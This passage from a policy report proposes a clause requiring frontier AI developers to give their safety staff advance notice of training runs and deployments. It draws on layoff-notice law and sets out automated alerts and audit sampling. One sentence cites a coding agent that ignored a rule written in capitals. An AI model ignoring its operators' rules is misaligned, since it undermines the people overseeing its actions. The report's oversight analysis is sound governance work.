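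The penalty helps explain why some employers don't give notice. Suppose 60 days of wages for a group of workers come to $3 million, and there is a one-in-three chance that the workers sue and win that amount. Giving no notice then costs the employer an average of $1 million, plus legal fees. Giving notice costs $3 million in wages, but the employer gets 60 days of work in return. Leaving legal fees aside, the employer saves money by not giving notice if that work is worth less than $2 million to it. Some employers instead send workers home at once and pay them for the 60 days, which protects their income but doesn't let them prepare while still at work.

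An incomplete record of notices can still warn people who look at all of it together. Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, collected WARN notices going back to 1990 and found that the number of workers named in them predicted new claims for unemployment insurance, most strongly one to two months ahead.

Notice seems to help the workers too. Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues studied layoffs in Sweden, where some collective agreements give longer notice to people who are at least 55 when they lose their jobs. They compared workers just above and just below that age, who should otherwise be similar. Those with longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs. They couldn't stop the layoff, but they could use the time to look for another job.

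### From layoffs to training runs

The WARN Act's record suggests that a statute might not solve Ana's problem. Employers often failed to give notice even though the law set a clear deadline and named the people to notify. A frontier developer would have stronger reasons to stay silent than most of those employers, since a secret training run can be worth far more than 60 days of wages. Such a company might see a $1 million fine under SB 53 as a modest fee.

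Narrow definitions also leave many workers without a right to notice. Three quarters of the layoffs in the GAO's count didn't meet the Act's conditions. A right to notice of training runs could easily be just as limited if it applied only above a compute threshold or only to models meant for sale.

Works councils partly address the fear of leaks. Their members have a legal duty to keep business secrets that the employer has marked as confidential, and the employer generally has to inform them even when the information is secret. The law makes an exception for the economic committee, a related body in larger companies, when sharing information would endanger a business secret. A developer could brief a small elected group of safety staff under a similar duty of confidentiality. This would inform some people outside senior management, though not most researchers.

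Other features of labour law are harder to copy. A worker laid off without notice finds out by the day of the layoff, and a court can calculate the lost wages. Ana may never learn that a training run took place. If she does, she will struggle to prove that the lack of notice harmed her, because the people it might have harmed are mostly outside the company. Private lawsuits, the main way the WARN Act is enforced, would therefore work badly for her, and a regulator or an inspector would have to look for violations.

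The GAO could estimate compliance only because the Labor Department had its own list of layoffs, built from unemployment insurance claims rather than employers' reports. No outside body keeps a comparable list of AI training runs or internal deployments. The notifications that the European Commission receives might become the start of one, but they come from the same developers whose compliance the list would be used to check.

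The German rule on dismissals is the most attractive rule to copy, but also the hardest to apply to AI training. Because a dismissal is a legal act, a court can declare that it never took effect. A court can't undo a training run in this way, since the compute has been used and the weights exist by the time anyone proves that the developer skipped the notice. A court or regulator could at most forbid the company to use or release the model.

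## How to write a notice right and check that it works

No law gives Ana a right to hear about training runs in advance, so her company would have to write one into its own policy. A developer can draft such a duty precisely, as OpenAI did in its rule for alerts about model behaviour, which defines the event, the recipients and the deadline. The clause below defines the same three things for the company's own decisions. It is an illustration written for this report, and its numbers are only a starting point.

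### A model clause

1. The company gives notice before it does any of the following:
   - starts training that it expects to use more than 10^25 operations, counting related runs on one model together
   - first lets a model at least as capable as its strongest released model use software tools, whether for training, testing or work
   - first lets staff use such a model for real work
   - gives anyone outside the company access to a new or altered model
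   - returns a withdrawn model to use, or weakens its safeguards.
2. Notice arrives at least 14 days before the event. Before internal deployment or release, the company's safety testers also have the model for those 14 days.
3. Notice goes to the heads of model testing, alignment, security and internal audit, to one person elected by the safety staff, and at the same moment to a named deputy for each.
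4. Notice states the model's codename, the planned dates, the expected compute and capabilities, the intended users, the safeguards, and who will test the model and for how long.
5. If the company brings the date forward, adds more than a quarter to the compute, widens access or drops a safeguard, it gives new notice and the 14 days start again. It reports other changes within two working days. A notice lapses if the event has not begun within 30 days of the stated date.
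6. Recipients keep the notice confidential, but may tell colleagues what they need to know to prepare tests. Nothing in this clause limits reports to the board, a regulator or another lawful authority.
7. If waiting would create a serious safety or security risk, or the law requires faster action, the chief executive may shorten the period in writing. Notice still goes out before the event, and internal audit reviews the decision within 30 days. Stopping a run or withdrawing a model never requires notice.
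8. If notice is late or missing, the company adds the missing days before the model or its successor moves to its next stage, and internal audit reports the breach to the board.

### Trigger events and lead time

The notice duty covers a list of decisions so that an auditor can check whether the company complied. A general duty to give notice of "significant decisions" would be harder to evade, because a manager would have to argue that a secret training run was insignificant, but nobody could check compliance without knowing how many significant decisions the company had made in a year. The list combines a compute figure with what the model can do and what it can access, since either alone would miss important cases.

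Ana needs a minimum of about 14 days' notice if her tests are ready and automation has halved the time they take. Otherwise she needs 22, so a cautious company would choose a month. The argument for the shorter period is that busy teams are more likely to keep to it.

Instead of requiring notice 14 days before a decision takes effect, the rule could require it while the plan can still change, as German law does for works councils. This would work better when executives settle on a launch in April but don't announce it until June. But safety staff and executives could argue for weeks about when the plan stopped being open to change, whereas a 14-day deadline is easy to check. A company could also combine two deadlines, requiring notice within five days of a decision and at least 14 days before it takes effect.

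### Recipients, content and changes of plan

Telling all the safety staff would make it hardest for managers to leave out potential critics, but would also create the most risk of a leak. The clause names five roles and five deputies, and on the earlier assumptions ten recipients create about a 5% chance of a leak. A single recipient would reduce that risk further, but could miss the entire notice period during a two-week holiday. Deputies get the notice at the same time because otherwise somebody would first have to realise that the main recipient was away. The elected member is included in case executives fill the other roles with people who never object.

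Another option is to set up a team that needs early knowledge to do its work. Stix and colleagues propose an internal deployment team that would test each highly advanced model before the company used it and report to an oversight board. The board, preferably made up of outside experts, would decide whether the deployment went ahead. This is much stronger than notice, but it doesn't cover training runs because it begins at internal deployment. They also propose that the company write a system card before deployment and share it with at least the staff allowed to use the model. Ana might not be among them, because the proposal limits access to those who need it.

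The most useful published list of what to put in a notice is in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025), which is about telling governments and the public. The list includes the start and end dates of training, the expected compute, a description of the data, the expected capabilities and any risk threshold the model might approach. It also covers which groups will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Belfield points out that companies already hold this information, so writing it down would cost very little compared with the training run.

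A fuller notice is also harder to fake, because its details must be consistent. Suppose a notice describes a run of 10^25 operations on 100,000 chips for 29 days. By the formula used earlier, those chips would complete about 10^26 operations in that time. Either the notice is wrong or the company is planning a run ten times larger, and Ana can ask which. A notice with only a codename and a date would reveal less if it leaked, but it would give her nothing to check.

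The clause restarts the clock only for changes that bring the event forward or make it riskier. If every change restarted the clock, a team that adjusted its plans each week could never begin and would soon stop reporting changes, but if no change did, a company could announce a small run and start a large one. A short postponement needs only a correction. A notice lapses after 30 days, so after a long postponement, such as Anthropic's move of its pretraining from November to January, the company would have to give new notice and wait another 14 days, which could run during the delay. The expiry date also stops a company from announcing on 1 January every run it might start that year.

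### Secrecy, emergencies and missed notices

Anthropic describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and Belfield notes that competition policy sometimes treats release dates and cost structures the same way. A company can respond by limiting either the number of people it tells or the amount of detail it gives them. For disclosure outside the company, Charnock and colleagues suggest high-level summaries for the public, some after a short delay, and fuller details for third parties under confidentiality agreements. A similar division could work inside the company. The ten recipients would get the full notice, and the other safety staff would get a monthly count of notices, without codenames, so that they would at least know the system was in use.

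Without an emergency exception, the company would probably break the rule the first time it had to retrain a public model quickly to close a dangerous flaw. But an exception for "urgent business needs" would defeat the rule, because a rival's launch always looks urgent. The company could instead let the recipients waive the notice period. They may be the best judges of whether they need it, but an executive who wants to launch tomorrow would press them to agree. The clause leaves the decision with the chief executive, who must give reasons to an auditor afterwards.

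If the company misses the notice deadline, the clause makes it wait that many extra days before using the finished model internally, which removes much of what it gained by staying silent. For example, if Ana gets notice of a training run four days before the start instead of fourteen, the company must wait ten extra days. The consequence could instead be a report to the board, which is easy to adopt but also easy to ignore, or a cut in the responsible executive's bonus, which is more personal but may be trivial next to the value of the run. The delay works only if somebody discovers the breach, and a company in a hurry might still accept the later wait.

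### Making notice automatic

The people who owe notice usually also have a deadline to meet. Some will forget, and others will persuade themselves that their event doesn't quite count. Tech Trenches tells of a coding agent that ignored a rule written in capital letters, and draws the lesson that "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws". A hook is software that runs whenever a particular event occurs. One for training runs could work like this:

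1. A researcher or an AI agent reserves chips for a project.
2. The reservation system adds the request to everything else reserved for the same model, so splitting a run into smaller jobs doesn't help.
3. If the total passes the size in the clause, the system sends the recipients the codename, the dates, the number of chips and the name of whoever made the request.
4. The project lead has two days to add what the software can't know, such as the model's expected capabilities.
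5. The system stores a copy that neither the project team nor the recipients can alter.

A change in permissions could also trigger a notice, such as when an administrator connects a model to the internet or opens it to a new group of staff. This would catch internal deployments, which may not require a large new reservation of computing power. Stix and colleagues recommend dashboards, system logs and audit trails to supervise how staff use internal models. A company that built those would already have most of what it needs to send notices.

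Automatic notice can also fail. Whoever administers the system can exempt a project, so any change to a hook should itself alert the auditor. If a hook breaks, it sends nothing, and Ana couldn't tell that from a month with nothing to report. A weekly message sent even when there is nothing to report would solve this. Researchers also reserve chips they never use, so some alerts will lead to nothing. If most do, the recipients will stop reading them.

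Advance notice is hardest to give when a team already has a large general compute allocation and starts a new run without reserving anything. The system then can't send its alert until the job starts, which may be too late for anyone to respond.

### Notice without a duty to wait

If the system alerts Ana at 9:00 and the run begins at 9:05, the company has complied with any rule that requires only advance notice. Automation ensures that the alert is sent, but it doesn't oblige the company to wait before starting the run. By contrast, Anthropic has announced a 14-day pause before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, but the announcement doesn't require it to tell staff when the pause has begun.

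A minimum lead time combines the two duties, but it differs from a power to delay. The company starts the notice period and can do so as early as it likes. If executives decide in April to launch on 20 June and tell Ana by 6 June, the launch goes ahead on time, even if she objects every day. With a power to delay launches by 14 days, she could say nothing until 19 June and then delay the launch until 4 July. She could also choose which launches to delay, and use the threat of delay to bargain.

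An executive in a hurry may see little difference between requiring notice and delaying a release. Suppose a model is ready on 10 June and a rival's announcement persuades the company to release it on 12 June. If the company gives notice on 10 June, a strict 14-day rule moves the launch to 24 June, 12 days later than planned.

The objection is right that a strictly enforced lead time delays decisions made at short notice, and a company that adopts one should count this as a real drawback. But the rule gives Ana no power to delay decisions, because she can't begin the wait, extend it or trade it for something else. The delay also falls mostly on unplanned decisions. Large training runs take weeks to prepare, and a team can give notice of a tool-using test while the model is still in training.

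If recipients could reject a notice as incomplete and restart the lead time, they would still have the power to delay decisions. Software should therefore check only that every required field has an entry, and the auditor should check later whether the entries were true.

The notice period can be enforced with a hard rule or a soft one. Under a hard rule, the system blocks the run or the opening of access until day 14. The clause uses a soft rule for most events, which lets the company go ahead early and face the consequences. This is closer to a pure notice right, but it doesn't prevent the first harm. For open weights, which nobody can recall, the hard rule seems worth the loss of flexibility.

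A wait can also be useful in itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks helped it move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Two weeks would presumably achieve less, but a company that accepts a six-week delay for security would have trouble arguing that two weeks' notice to its safety staff is too long.

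### Who should do the checking

The executives who owe notice shouldn't also judge whether they gave it. Schuett argues that frontier developers need internal audit, the third line in the Three Lines Model, partly because directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. Internal auditors would tell the board how far it can trust those accounts. Schuett adds that the auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers, so Ana could report a missed notice to someone other than the executive who failed to give it.

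Schuett also acknowledges the limits of audits. They take up senior researchers' time and can indirectly delay decisions. If auditors had found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4, the board might have demanded a new one, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people know both auditing and AI. For notice, managers' influence is a bigger problem than the shortage of expertise, because the audits examine the managers themselves, and comparing two dates takes little knowledge of machine learning.

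When Schuett wrote, none of the frontier developers seemed to have such a function. Microsoft's safety framework mentions independent internal audit, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives it only half marks for this because it is unclear whether the auditors examine the controls on frontier AI risks or only check that staff follow the procedure.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because auditors on the staff can examine sensitive systems without any data leaving the company, while outsiders have more credibility. The same arrangement seems right for auditing notice, partly because outsiders need not own shares in the company. Anthropic says its outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate,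 and an employee paid partly in shares couldn't meet that standard.

High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so under annual audits a broken notice system could go undetected for three releases. They describe continuous auditing as expensive to set up, but it suits notice unusually well because reservations and messages carry timestamps that software can compare every day. They also warn against relying on documents. Equifax, the credit bureau, had written policies for handling security incidents and still left known vulnerabilities unpatched before its breach in 2017. An auditor who read only the notice policy could likewise miss that staff weren't getting notice.

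Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could do this work too. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

An audit of notice can produce a useful public result even if the underlying evidence stays confidential. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done this. An audit of notice would need much less redaction. It could publish the share of events with timely notice without revealing what any model can do or how the company trained it.

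### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor examines a year at Ana's company, which has adopted the clause. The auditor starts with the compute ledger, which records the chips each project used and for how long, and finds 40 trigger events. The auditor then looks for a notice matching each one.

| Result | Events | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at least 14 days before | 25 | 62.5% |
| Notice before the event, but less than 14 days | 9 | 22.5% |
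| No advance notice | 6 | 15% |

Coverage is 34 out of 40 events, or 85%, but only 25 events, or 62.5%, had the full lead time. The company might prefer to say that 25 of its 34 notices, or 74%, were on time, which leaves out the six events it never announced. If the auditor had taken the list of events from the notices, coverage would have been 100% however many events the company had failed to announce.

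The list must therefore come from a record that the notifying team doesn't control, such as the chip scheduler's logs or the finance department's invoices. The auditor can also check whether the ledger is complete. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 72 million in a 30-day month, so leaving such a run out of the ledger would leave nearly a tenth of the month's capacity unexplained. This check would miss chips rented elsewhere unless the auditor also saw the bills. Internal deployments may use too little compute to stand out, so the auditor needs the access logs to find them.

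Timestamps don't show whether a notice was accurate or whether anyone read it, so the auditor has to ask recipients when they first learned of the event and whether the notice described it accurately. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Private interviews would help here too, because staff may be reluctant to say in front of a manager that the manager told them late.

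### What a clean sample can prove

With 40 events, the auditor can check them all. Changes in access permissions may run into the thousands, so there the auditor would have to take a sample. Suppose 30 events drawn at random from a long list all turn out to have had proper notice. This doesn't show that the company never misses one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of drawing 30 events without a miss is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

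p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If an auditor checks a sample of 30 events and finds no misses, the company could still be missing up to about 10% of events, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this limit. To lower it to 5%, the auditor would need 59 events without a miss, and to lower it to 1%, 299.

The auditor should draw the sample after the period ends, without saying beforehand which months it will cover. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. That is a good reason to have audits, but it also means a month announced in advance will probably look better than the rest of the year.

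Secret projects need their own audit sample. Suppose a company has 200 trigger events in a year, ten of them in secret projects, and gives notice of every event except those ten. A random sample of 30 will include one or two secret events on average, but has about a 19% chance of including none. In that case, the auditor would find no missed notices, even though the company had hidden all the events it most wanted to hide. The true miss rate of 5% is within the 10% that a clean sample allows, so the auditor's calculation would be correct but would still mislead the board.

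The remedy is to put the secret events on a separate list and check all ten. The auditor needs clearance to see the secret projects' codenames and dates, but not their methods. If the chief executive can keep a project off that list too, sampling can't find it, and the auditor's best chance is to look for chip-hours that no listed project accounts for.
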